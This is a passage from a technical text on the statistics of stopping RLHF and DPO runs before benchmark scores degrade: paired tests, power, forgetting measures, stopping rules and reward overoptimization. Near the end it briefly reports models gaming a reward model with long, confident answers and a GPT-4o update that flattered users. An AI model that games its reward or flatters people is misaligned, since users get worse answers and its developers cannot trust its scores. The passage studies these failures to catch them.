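$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If 60 GSM8K items go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, the drop is 20/1,319, or 1.5 points. Its standard error is 10/1,319, or 0.76 points, which gives $z = 2.0$. An unpaired calculation, assuming a starting score of 85 percent, gives a standard error of 1.42 points and a $z$ of only 1.1. Chance alone would produce a drop this large about 14 percent of the time by the unpaired calculation, which few people would find alarming, but a little under 3 percent of the time by the paired one.

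The statistician Quinn McNemar published this test in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided form of it. If training has done no net harm, each changed item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the number of losses is distributed like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is 2.8 percent. The one-sided form tests only for losses, which suits a developer deciding whether to stop.

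Kübler and colleagues designed their method for compressed models rather than preference-trained ones, but it also tests whether a changed model is worse than the original. They calculate that, with accuracy near 50 percent and 10 percent of items changing, ignoring the pairing overstates the sampling error by a factor of about 2.2. Their results also show that the number of changed items alone doesn't reliably indicate a loss of accuracy. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B changed 8.7 percent of about 25,000 items with no overall loss, while another changed 9.0 percent and lost 0.79 points, a drop that would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

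### How small a drop a benchmark can reveal

A test that finds no significant drop is reassuring only if it would probably have found one. Power is the probability that a test detects a real drop of a given size. Let $f$ be the share of items that change in either direction and $\delta$ the true drop. Then $z$ is on average $\delta\sqrt{n/f}$. A one-sided 5 percent test raises an alarm when $z$ exceeds 1.645, and for this to happen 80 percent of the time the average has to be 0.842 higher still. Setting $\delta\sqrt{n/f} = 2.49$ gives

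$$n \approx 6.18\,\frac{f}{\delta^2}.$$

If 8 percent of items change, detecting a 1-point drop takes $6.18 \times 0.08 / 0.01^2$, or about 4,950 items. A two-sided test, which also looks for gains, would need about 6,300. The one-sided formula also gives the smallest drop that each benchmark can detect four times out of five. With the same 8 percent, that is 5.5 points for HumanEval, 2.3 for RuBQ, 2.0 for WinoGrande, 1.9 for GSM8K and 0.6 for MMLU. Of the five, only MMLU can reliably detect a 1-point drop.

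HumanEval's figure is also rough, because 8 percent of 164 is only 13 items and the formula relies on a large-sample approximation. With 13 changed items, a drop is significant at the 5 percent level in the exact test only if at least 10 of them are losses. A checkpoint that loses nine problems and gains four has dropped three points, which a developer can't distinguish from chance.

The 8 percent is an assumption. The true share depends on how far training has moved the model, and it can be much higher. Harmon and colleagues' figures for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B imply that at least 17 percent of items changed between the base model and the final one. At that rate, detecting a 1-point drop takes more than 10,000 items. A short preference-training run should change a much smaller share, which developers can measure by comparing an early checkpoint with the SFT model and counting the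 items that changed.

Items whose outcome never changes add computing time without helping the test, since $b$ and $c$ don't include them. Kübler and colleagues therefore suggest removing them. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro ten times each at a low temperature, and 5,604 questions had the same outcome every time. Removing those cuts the benchmark by nearly half, and the remaining questions still contained 86 to 89 percent of the changes that two compressed versions of the model produced. As with other subsets, the final checkpoint still needs the full benchmark. The original model always gets many of the removed questions right, and if preference training does serious damage, some of it will show up there.

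### Testing several benchmarks together

If a developer tests five benchmarks separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23 percent. Testing again at every checkpoint raises the chance further, so the stopping rule has to allow for that.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into a single verdict. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from every benchmark as if they came from one large test. It works best when training harms many skills a little, but MMLU would supply 79 percent of the items in the suite of five and could easily hide a collapse in coding. The max-drop test takes the largest $z$ among the five benchmarks and simulates how large that maximum would be by chance. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values (the probabilities of seeing such a drop by chance) and falls between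 the other two in sensitivity.

The choice of test can change the conclusion. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, which is not significant, while the other two tests gave about 0.013. Preference training is likely to affect skills unevenly, so a developer should not rely on the pooled test alone. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three tests is significant, which can increase the false-alarm rate to as much as 15 percent when each test uses the 5 percent level.

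### Losses and gains that cancel

If a model loses 60 items and gains 60 others, its measured drop is zero, but anyone who relied on the lost answers is worse off. Harmon and colleagues point out that recalling one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, so they report losses and gains separately. Forgetting is $F = b/n$, the share of items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is $B = c/n$, the share that go from wrong to right.

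In the October 2025 preprint, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B has forgetting of 8.0 percent and backward transfer of 8.9 percent after a correction for guessing, so its average score hardly changed. But the model lost 23.4 percent and gained 5.1 percent on one group of knowledge questions, and lost 6.2 percent and gained 17.8 percent in mathematics.

The correction is needed because guessing also makes items change. If two models guess at random between two options, 25 percent of items will count as forgotten although neither model knew anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $m$ options. A guess is wrong $m-1$ times as often as it is right. So if the model's accuracy before training is $a$, the share of items it got right by luck is $(1-a)/(m-1)$. To estimate how many of those lucky answers turn wrong, they multiply by the share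 of items the model gets wrong afterwards, $1-a'$:

$$F_{\text{adj}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{(1-a)(1-a')}{m-1},\; 0\right).$$

The correction for backward transfer is the probability that an item is wrong before training and right by luck afterwards, which works out to the same product. Subtracting the same amount from both measures leaves their difference unchanged, so $F_{\text{adj}} - B_{\text{adj}}$ is still the plain drop in accuracy unless either measure reaches zero.

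In the paper's example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent, with raw forgetting of 10 percent. The lucky share is 0.20/3, or 6.7 percent. Multiplying this by 0.30 gives 2 points, so the adjusted forgetting under the paper's formula is 8 percent. Both the preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026 incorrectly give it as "about 6%".

The correction is probably too small. It multiplies the share of lucky answers by the error rate over all items, as if a lucky answer were no more likely to turn wrong than a known one. If a model scores 80 percent twice, knows the same answers both times and guesses afresh on the rest, it guesses on 26.7 percent of the items and gets a quarter of those right. On the second attempt it misses three quarters of these lucky answers, which is 5 percent of all items. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so 3.7 points of apparent forgetting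 remain even though the model has forgotten nothing.

Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter one that counts an item only when two runs of each model agree on it, and the two measures were highly correlated. The correlation supports using the adjusted figures to compare models, but gives less support for using them to say exactly how much a model forgot. A developer can get a more direct baseline by running the SFT model twice with different random seeds and counting how many items change with no training between runs.

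Forgetting is also limited to the share of items the model could answer without guessing at the start, which is $k$ in the earlier formula for WinoGrande. A model that scores 80 percent on a four-option test can forget at most 73 percent of the items, and one that scores 30 percent can forget at most 7 percent. Low forgetting in a weak model is therefore not evidence that the training was gentle.

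### Reruns, decoding samples and training seeds

Some benchmark items change outcome between runs of the same model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice at temperature 0 with the same command, and 1.3 percent of about 25,000 items had a different outcome. With different hardware, software or number of processors, the figure was 2.4 to 2.8 percent. This happens because computers add long lists of numbers in varying orders, which causes tiny rounding differences that occasionally change the choice of a token. The changes nearly cancelled out, and no overall score moved by more than 0.14 points. Reasoning models write much longer answers, which gives small differences more chances to grow. Kübler and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found deviations of up to 9 percent in such models.

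Sampling at a temperature above zero adds more noise. Lambert reports the standard deviation between repeated runs for the Olmo 3 project, measured over three runs of each of 14 models.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation of one run | Standard deviation of a difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.22 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | 1.48 | 2.1 |

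The last column multiplies the first by $\sqrt{2}$ because both the reference score and the checkpoint score are noisy. A 2-point fall on GPQA is therefore about what to expect from running the same model twice. The paired test already allows for this noise, since random changes increase $b+c$ and the standard error.

A developer can reduce decoding noise by drawing several answers to each question and averaging their scores. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, and averaging shrinks only the second part. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can't exceed two thirds. With several answers, each question's score can be a fraction instead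 of only 0 or 1. The standard error of the drop is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions.

It makes sense to spend most of the extra samples on the reference model, because the developer has to evaluate it only once. In one of Miller's examples, question difficulty is evenly spread and the two models' scores are moderately correlated. Sampling ten answers per question from the reference model and one from each checkpoint then reduces the variance of the difference by 34 percent. Sampling two answers per question from each model reduces it by 37.5 percent but doubles the compute needed to evaluate each checkpoint.

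Multiple-choice tests scored by probability have no decoding noise. On these tests, the developer can detect smaller changes by recording the probability of the correct option instead of marking the answer right or wrong. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, this measure captures the drop, while ordinary scoring still marks the item correct. The model may only have become less confident, though, so a fall in this measure is weaker evidence of lost skill than a fall in accuracy.

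These figures come from evaluating a fixed model repeatedly. Preference training is also random, since the order of the prompts and the answers the model samples differ from run to run. Two runs of the same recipe will therefore produce somewhat different models, and no paired test on a single checkpoint can measure how different. A developer deciding whether to stop can ignore this variation, because they only need to know whether this checkpoint is worse than the SFT model. But it matters a great deal for a claim that a method lowers GSM8K scores by two points. Suppose three runs give drops that vary with a standard deviation of one point. The 95 percent interval around their average is then about ±2.5 points, and sampling more answers from the three finished models would do little to narrow it.

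## Setting the stopping rule

### How one team stopped its runs

A stopping rule determines from a series of benchmark scores whether to continue a run or end it. Kutalev and Markoff, who describe theirs in a few sentences, needed one because of how they had stabilized PPO.

PPO bases each update on an answer's advantage, roughly how much better the answer scored than expected. The scores from their reward model varied so widely that training was unstable. They tried another team's fix, which rescales the scores using a moving average and standard deviation, but runs still diverged without warning. Rescaling the advantages within each batch worked much better. This kept the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, about the same size throughout, and training stayed stable for a long time.

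Late in a run, once the reward has stopped growing, the remaining differences between answers are probably mostly noise, and the same rescaling enlarges them to the size of earlier, useful differences. The updates stay as large as before, but their direction becomes chaotic and the model slowly deteriorates. The team therefore had to stop, or lower the learning rate, after most of the reward growth but before the damage. While training a 7-billion-parameter model, they ran their five benchmarks and some other tests, and stopped when any score began to worsen.

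They report that the final model's scores fell insignificantly or not at all. The rule nearly guarantees this, since a run that ends at the first sign of a fall can't show a large one. They published no table of benchmark scores, no tolerance and no evaluation interval. They also report no run that ignored the rule, so nobody can tell how much damage it prevented. When people compared the two models' answers, the PPO model did better than the SFT model on some types of task and worse on others.

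With DPO, the team used the same benchmarks to choose training settings and to decide which finished models to include in a human comparison. They excluded any model whose scores had dropped. Three models remained, each trained on different preference data.

| Preference data | Size | Human preference, DPO to SFT | Task types that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from other models | about 200,000 pairs | 57 to 43 | some (the text gives no number) |
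| Pairs in which the SFT model finds both answers likely | about 380,000 pairs | 64 to 36 | 2 of 10, slightly |
| The SFT model's own answers | about 11,000 pairs | 64 to 36 | none |

All three models had passed the same benchmark screen, yet Kutalev and Markoff considered the first one's losses unacceptable despite its average gain. The benchmarks may well have screened out badly damaged models earlier, but they didn't detect the losses that people noticed in the first model. The improvement from the first row to the third probably came from better preference data.

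### The parts of a rule

"Stop when any score begins to deteriorate" leaves most of the decision to whoever is watching the run. A rule that two people would apply in the same way has to fix six things:

- the reference score from which to measure a drop
- the tolerance, or how large a drop is acceptable
- the patience, or how many bad evaluations in a row end the run
- the evaluation interval
- the trigger, which can be any single benchmark or an average
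- the checkpoint to keep after stopping

Prechelt (1998), in *Early Stopping*, compared 14 stopping criteria on small neural networks. The simplest of them tracks the error on held-out examples and stops when it exceeds the lowest error so far by a set percentage. For a benchmark score $S(t)$ at checkpoint $t$, the natural adaptation is the fall from the best score so far, in points:

$$D(t) = \max_{t' \le t} S(t') - S(t)$$

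The run ends when $D(t)$ exceeds the tolerance. Measuring $D(t)$ in percentage points of accuracy works better here than measuring it as a percentage of the error, as Prechelt does. A one-point fall from 95 percent accuracy raises the error rate by a fifth, while the same fall from 50 percent raises it by a fiftieth, so a percentage rule would be very sensitive to small drops on saturated benchmarks.

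Measuring from the best score so far can give a different answer from measuring from the SFT model's score. If GSM8K rises five points early in the run and then falls three, $D$ is three points, but the model is still two points above the SFT model. A developer who wants to protect the early gain should measure from the best score, and one who only wants to avoid an alignment tax should measure from the SFT model's score. The best score so far is also partly luck. The best of ten equally good checkpoints scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level, which makes later checkpoints look worse than they are, and the SFT model's score doesn't have this bias.

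Prechelt also tested criteria that count successive increases in error, however small, which is a form of patience. A third group divides the loss by recent training progress, on the theory that the network often repairs early losses while it is still learning fast. An RLHF version would tolerate a small benchmark drop while the reward is climbing steeply and become stricter once the reward levels off. This fits Kutalev and Markoff's account of when the damage occurs.

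Real error curves are bumpy, so one worse result is poor grounds for stopping. One of Prechelt's curves had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the lowest was at epoch 205. Over 1,296 runs, slower stopping criteria reduced test error by about 4 percent but took about four times as long. This trade-off doesn't carry over to RLHF, because Prechelt's held-out error measured what the network was learning to do. In RLHF, the benchmarks measure what the developer wants to preserve, and the reason to continue training is to make the answers more pleasing.

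That difference also affects which checkpoint to keep. Prechelt keeps the one with the lowest held-out error. After RLHF, choosing the checkpoint with the best benchmark score would often select a very early one, or even the SFT model. It makes more sense to discard the checkpoints that exceed the tolerance and keep the one people like best among the rest. A common form of patience needs the same adjustment. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) includes a rule that stops a run after two rounds without improvement in held-out accuracy. That suits training meant to raise that accuracy, but a benchmark outside the reward should ideally stay flat, so the rule would end almost every run.

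Patience and the evaluation interval determine how long damage can continue. With a patience of two and an evaluation every 500 steps, the run goes on for up to 1,000 steps after the damage starts, even if both evaluations detect it. The damage can come quickly. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward from a language model that graded each answer against a list of criteria. They scored the model being trained on 81 held-out prompts every five steps. Its score was above the starting value of 0.756 from step 15 to step 35, but had fallen to 0.629 at step 45.

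The average score is a weak trigger for stopping because a ten-point drop on one of five benchmarks lowers it by only two points. Stopping when any one benchmark falls too far catches that drop but also causes more false alarms.

### Where tolerances come from

Published tolerances are mostly rules of thumb. The blog post *The Generalization Cliff* (tianpan.co, 2026) suggests allowing a drop of no more than 2 percent on MMLU as a starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts the stopping point at a drop of typically 2 to 5 percent on MMLU. Neither figure is based on evidence that users start to notice a loss at that size, or that damage becomes harder to repair beyond it. A "2 percent" drop is also ambiguous, because from a score of 80 it could mean 2 points or 1.6.

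A 2-point drop means very different things on different benchmarks. On MMLU, if 8 percent of items switch between correct and incorrect, it is more than eight standard errors, so the loss is almost certainly real and has been detectable for some time. On HumanEval, it is about three problems. On WinoGrande, correcting for guessing doubles the drop to 4 points.

A sensible tolerance depends on how much the lost ability matters to the product. A company that sells a coding assistant might accept a three-point drop on WinoGrande but almost no drop on code. The developer then has to check whether the benchmark can detect a drop of the chosen size. If it can't, the benchmark needs more items, because a tighter threshold would only stop training in response to noise.

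### Harm shown or harm ruled out

Given a tolerance, a developer can stop when the evidence shows that the drop exceeds it, or continue only while the evidence rules that out. Let $d$ be the measured drop, $s$ its standard error from the paired comparison and $\tau$ the tolerance. With one-sided 95 percent bounds, the first rule stops when

$$d - 1.645\,s > \tau,$$

and the second continues only while

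$$d + 1.645\,s < \tau.$$

In the earlier GSM8K example, with 60 losses and 40 gains, the drop was 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.76, which gives bounds of 0.3 and 2.8 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the first rule continues training because the true drop could easily be below 2, while the second stops because it could also be above 2. The rules disagree over a wide range of observed drops because the test has too few items to determine whether the true drop exceeds the tolerance.

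*AdapBench* (2026), a system that checks whether new software has become slower, uses the first kind of rule, reporting a change only when the whole interval lies beyond a 3 percent band. NVIDIA's *quality gate*, a tool for deciding whether to release a changed model, uses one command to test whether a drop is statistically real and another to check whether the drop is within tolerance and whether there is enough evidence to say so. A statistically real drop can still be small enough to accept, and a sample too small to trust can show a drop larger than the tolerance.

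The second rule requires a large benchmark. If 8 percent of items switch between correct and incorrect and the model has no real loss in accuracy, a benchmark needs about 1,240 items to rule out a 2-point drop four times out of five. GSM8K and WinoGrande are just large enough, but RuBQ is too small. On HumanEval, the upper bound on the drop would be about 3.6 points even for a checkpoint that scored the same as the SFT model, so the rule would end every run at the first evaluation.

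If continuing a run turns out to be a mistake, the developer has wasted computing time but can return to an earlier checkpoint. Releasing a model by mistake affects its users. This is a good reason to use the first rule during training and the second for the checkpoint that the developer finally accepts.

### False alarms when nothing has changed

Suppose training changes no skill, so that each score is equally likely to land above or below the SFT model's. With five independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one score lands below is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97 percent. A literal rule of "stop if any score falls" would therefore end nearly every run at the first checkpoint. Kutalev and Markoff trained well past that point, so they must have ignored small falls.

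Requiring statistical significance helps less than one might expect, because the developer repeats the tests at every checkpoint. The table assumes the five benchmarks are independent.

| Rule | Evaluations | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five scores below the reference | 1 | 97% |
| Any of five significant at the one-sided 5% level | 1 | 23% |
| Any of five significant at that level | 10, independent | 92% |
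| The same benchmark significant twice in a row | 10, independent | 10% |
| Two falls in a row on one benchmark | 7 | 60% |
| Three falls in a row on one benchmark | 7 | 14% |
| Two falls in a row on any of five | 7 | 99% |

The figure of 92 percent is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, for five tests at each of ten checkpoints. It is somewhat too high for a real run, because every checkpoint is compared with the same reference score, and false alarms cluster in the runs where that score is high by chance. When the reference score is as noisy as the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 76 percent. But the shared reference also makes patience less effective, raising the chance that at least one benchmark is significant twice in a row from 10 to about 25 percent. Neighboring checkpoints are also similar models, so their chance successes and failures tend to fall on the same items, which weakens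 patience further.

The 60 percent chance of two falls in a row comes from counting all 5,040 possible orders of seven scores, of which 3,023 contain at least one such pair of falls. The chance is this high because three scores in random order form two successive falls one time in six, and seven evaluations contain five overlapping sets of three. The rule checks only whether each score is lower than the last, so the size of the noise makes no difference. Random variation of a tenth of a point triggers the rule as often as variation of several points.

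### Correcting for repeated tests

The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five benchmarks and ten checkpoints, each of the 50 tests uses a level of 0.1 percent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to at most 5 percent. A drop must then exceed 3.09 standard errors instead of 1.645. If 8 percent of items again change, the smallest drop detectable four times out of five rises from 1.9 to 3.1 points on GSM8K, from 0.6 to 0.9 on MMLU, and from 5.5 to 8.7 on HumanEval. A developer who formally tests only three planned checkpoints and watches the rest needs 15 tests and can detect a drop of 2.8 points on GSM8K.

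Another approach is to use an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error rate however often the analyst looks at the data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), written for companies that compare versions of a web page, explains that if an analyst watches an ordinary test and stops the first time it is significant, the chance of a false alarm climbs toward 100 percent as the data grow.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the evidence in such a test as a bettor's winnings in a fair game. For the paired comparison, the bettor starts with 1 dollar and goes through the changed items one at a time, betting a fifth of the current money that each one is a loss. The money is multiplied by 1.2 if the item is a loss and by 0.8 if it is a gain. If training has done no harm, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is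 at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the total after every item and raise the alarm if it reaches 20 dollars.

With 60 losses and 40 gains, the bettor has $1.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40}$, or about 7.50 dollars. That isn't enough, although the same result was significant under the ordinary paired test. With 120 losses and 80 gains, the bettor would have about 56 dollars. Being able to check the results at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive.

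*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 items and compared them at 200 points. Ordinary tests at the 5 percent level made a mistake in 30 to 51 percent of runs, while an anytime-valid test did so in 1.6 percent. In a training run, however, each checkpoint is a new model answering the same items. An anytime-valid test works well for scoring one checkpoint in batches and stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but each new checkpoint requires a new test, so the developer still has to divide the allowed error rate by the number of tests.

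Repeating a suspicious evaluation is also worthwhile, since it takes extra compute only after an alarm. Sampling new responses to the same items removes only the decoding noise, so a more reliable check also needs items the stopping rule hasn't used.

### EvalStop

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a stopping rule on many runs at once, though only in simulation. The rule is designed for cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. When an RLHF job's score falls at two evaluations in a row, the software ends the job, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint.

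The main experiment simulated 200 jobs on 64 processors, 80 percent of them RLHF, with five random seeds. Sixty percent of the RLHF jobs imitated reward overoptimization, with a benchmark score that peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through training and then fell by 10 to 30 points. In the other 40 percent, the healthy jobs, the underlying score rose until the end. The software evaluated each RLHF job after every 15 percent of its training.

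Of the jobs EvalStop ended, 98.3 percent were overoptimizing. It caught 99.3 percent of all overoptimizing jobs and wrongly ended 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. Two simpler rules did much worse. Ending every RLHF job at 65 percent of its planned length wrongly ended 64.5 percent of the healthy jobs, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed more than half of the overoptimizing ones. Training loss levels off in both kinds of job, so it can't distinguish them.

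Patience, the number of falls required to stop a job, had a strong effect. EvalStop ended 127 jobs with a patience of one (one caption gives 160), 93 with two, 57 with three and only 2 with four. Since about 96 jobs were overoptimizing, a patience of three must have missed many of them. Some jobs finish before they can show enough falls. For example, a job that peaks at 65 percent of its run and is evaluated every 15 percent cannot show four. More frequent evaluation helped for the same reason. Evaluating every 5 percent of the run raised the share of planned computing time saved from 9.9 percent to 24.1 percent, while evaluating every 30 percent saved almost nothing.

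EvalStop gradually became less accurate as noise increased. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 12 points lowered the share of correct stops from 100 to 81 percent and raised the share of healthy jobs that EvalStop ended from 0 to 14 percent.

These results depend heavily on the shape of the simulated curves. Scores in the simulated healthy runs kept rising, so two falls in a row were rare. An untargeted benchmark such as WinoGrande would more likely stay flat in a healthy run, and on a flat curve two falls in a row occur in more than half of all runs. The false-positive rate of 1.5 percent is therefore a poor estimate for untargeted benchmarks, and a rule applied to five flat benchmarks would stop nearly every run.

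The simulated drops were also far larger than a typical alignment tax of a few points. A 2-point loss on GSM8K is about two and a half times the standard error of a paired comparison. The simulated drops have the same ratio to noise when the noise is roughly 5 points, and at that level the rule raised false alarms on 7.2 percent of the healthy jobs, even though their scores were rising. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are synthetic and say the main missing validation is to replay the rule on real training records. They also expect more false alarms if the noise is correlated between successive evaluations, as it probably is with a fixed set of benchmark items.

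EvalStop has no tolerance, so two drops of a tenth of a point count as much as two drops of ten points. Adding a tolerance, measured from the SFT model's score, would remove most of the false alarms on flat benchmarks. The simulation is better evidence that even a good rule stops the run too late to save anything if the evaluation interval is too long.

### Why the chosen checkpoint looks too good

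If a developer picks the checkpoint with the best score, that score is biased upward, because the checkpoint may have come first partly through luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics. They split the test items into halves and chose the best checkpoint on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

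They also chose checkpoints using separate validation questions. Using about 310 questions instead of 32 raised the chosen checkpoint's score by 0.32 points, but that checkpoint was still not clearly better than the last one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems to train three models of at most about a billion parameters each, then tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. The checkpoint that did best on validation questions beat the last one in six of the 12 comparisons and lost the other six.

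In both studies, models trained directly on mathematics or common sense were tested on related skills, so the last checkpoint was usually a good one. These results don't show that early stopping is pointless. In the run that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, the last checkpoint would have been a terrible choice. Stopping rules are much more useful for avoiding serious damage than for finding the best of several similar checkpoints.

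The same run also illustrates selection bias. Rao and Callison-Burch trained for 50 steps, looked at the ten evaluations and chose step 25, which had the highest score, 0.795. The gain over the starting model was 0.039, with a p-value of 0.032 that doesn't correct for choosing the best of ten. They acknowledge that they had no separate test set. When they drew new answers from both models and had a different language model grade them, the gain was 0.023 with a p-value of 0.243. Some of that difference may come from the new grader rather than from selection bias. The score later fell 0.166 from its peak, which is too much for selection bias to explain.

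Reporting the same benchmark score that was used to choose a checkpoint makes the alignment tax look smaller than it is. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best GSM8K score and reports that score has partly selected for good luck on GSM8K. When a low score triggers a stop, the bias runs the other way, because that score tends to be an unlucky one and the model is usually slightly better than the score suggests.

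The remedy is to keep some test items out of the stopping decision and use them once, on the final checkpoint. MMLU is large enough to split in half. Splitting GSM8K would make the score on each half about 1.4 times as noisy as the full-set score, so it is better to use the whole set for stopping and a different arithmetic benchmark for the report.

### One run under three rules

In this invented run, the model starts to lose mathematical ability after step 400, and every other change in the benchmark scores is noise. The reward column gives the gain over the SFT model.

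| Step | Reward | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | WinoGrande | RuBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 0.0 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 78.4 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 77.9 | 61.6 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 42.5 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 68.1 | 73.8 | 42.1 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 77.5 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 | 41.9 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 76.4 | 62.2 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 42.3 |
| 600 | 1.7 | 74.7 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 41.6 |
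| 700 | 1.7 | 73.2 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 73.7 | 42.0 |

If the rule is to stop when any score is below the reference, the run ends at step 100, because the model solves two fewer HumanEval problems than the reference. The developer keeps the SFT model and gains nothing from the training.

The EvalStop rule, applied to each benchmark separately, ends the run at step 300 because the WinoGrande score has fallen twice in a row, by six sentences in total. The developer goes back to step 100, before the two falls, and keeps about a third of the available reward.

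The third rule stops the run when the same benchmark score is more than 2 points below the SFT model's at two evaluations in a row and the paired test is significant both times after correction for 35 tests. HumanEval is down more than 2 points at step 300 but recovers at step 400. GSM8K is down 3.3 points at step 600 and 4.8 at step 700. If 8 percent of its items have changed each time, those drops are 4.3 and 6.1 standard errors, above the required 3.0, so the run ends at step 700.

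The developer then looks for the latest checkpoint at which the four larger benchmarks rule out a drop of more than 2 points. Step 500 fails because its GSM8K drop of 1.6 points has an upper bound of 2.9. Step 400 passes with an upper bound of 1.8 and has nearly 90 percent of the reward gain. This rule discards 300 steps of training, and it would probably miss a real five-point loss on HumanEval.

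## Other stopping signals: reward scores, KL distance and human comparison

In the invented run, the benchmark rule selected the checkpoint at step 400, which had nearly 90 percent of the reward gain. That gain may not have meant better answers, because reward overoptimization can make answers worse while all five benchmark scores stay flat.

### Failures that benchmarks miss

A GSM8K scoring script checks only the final number, so a correct solution followed by three paragraphs of padding gets full marks. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives examples of models that learned to write long, confident answers that were no more helpful. It also describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. The model responded with admiration to a user who claimed to be both a "god" and a "prophet". Neither GSM8K nor MMLU tests for flattery. One of Kutalev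 and Markoff's DPO models passed their benchmark screen but did worse on some types of task when people compared its answers.

Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal overoptimization if the same reward model scores the responses. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized model earns more reward on new prompts too, but the reward no longer matches what people want.

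| Signal | What it can reveal | When it reacts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | lost skill in the areas tested | once the loss exceeds sampling error | one run of the suite per checkpoint |
| Training reward | whether the model is still gaining reward | at every step | none |
| KL distance | how far the model has drifted | at every step | almost none |
| Second reward model | gains that only the first reward model credits | often before quality falls | part of the preference data |
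| Outlier detector | answers unlike the SFT model's | around the start of overoptimization | a special reward model |
| Language model as judge | answers that are worse by the judge's standards | after quality starts to fall | two judgments per prompt |
| Human comparison | answers that people like less | days later | the highest of all |

### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring overoptimization directly would take a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a language model against a proxy with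 PPO and scored its answers with both reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured drift as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For PPO, this formula fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, so no weights change. There the formula was

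$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. After fitting the second formula to data up to $n = 1{,}000$, the team correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The PPO formula also shows how much it costs to stop at the wrong time. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $x = d/d^*$, the share of the peak gain that the model has at any distance is $x(1-\ln x)$. At half the ideal distance it has 85 percent, at twice the distance 61 percent, and at 2.7 times the distance nothing. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time. A run that stops at half the ideal length therefore loses 15 percent of the possible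 gain, while one that goes on for twice the ideal length loses 39 percent. When in doubt, it is better to stop early. (The formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it is unreliable for very short runs.)

Noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so quality keeps rising, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the language model will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

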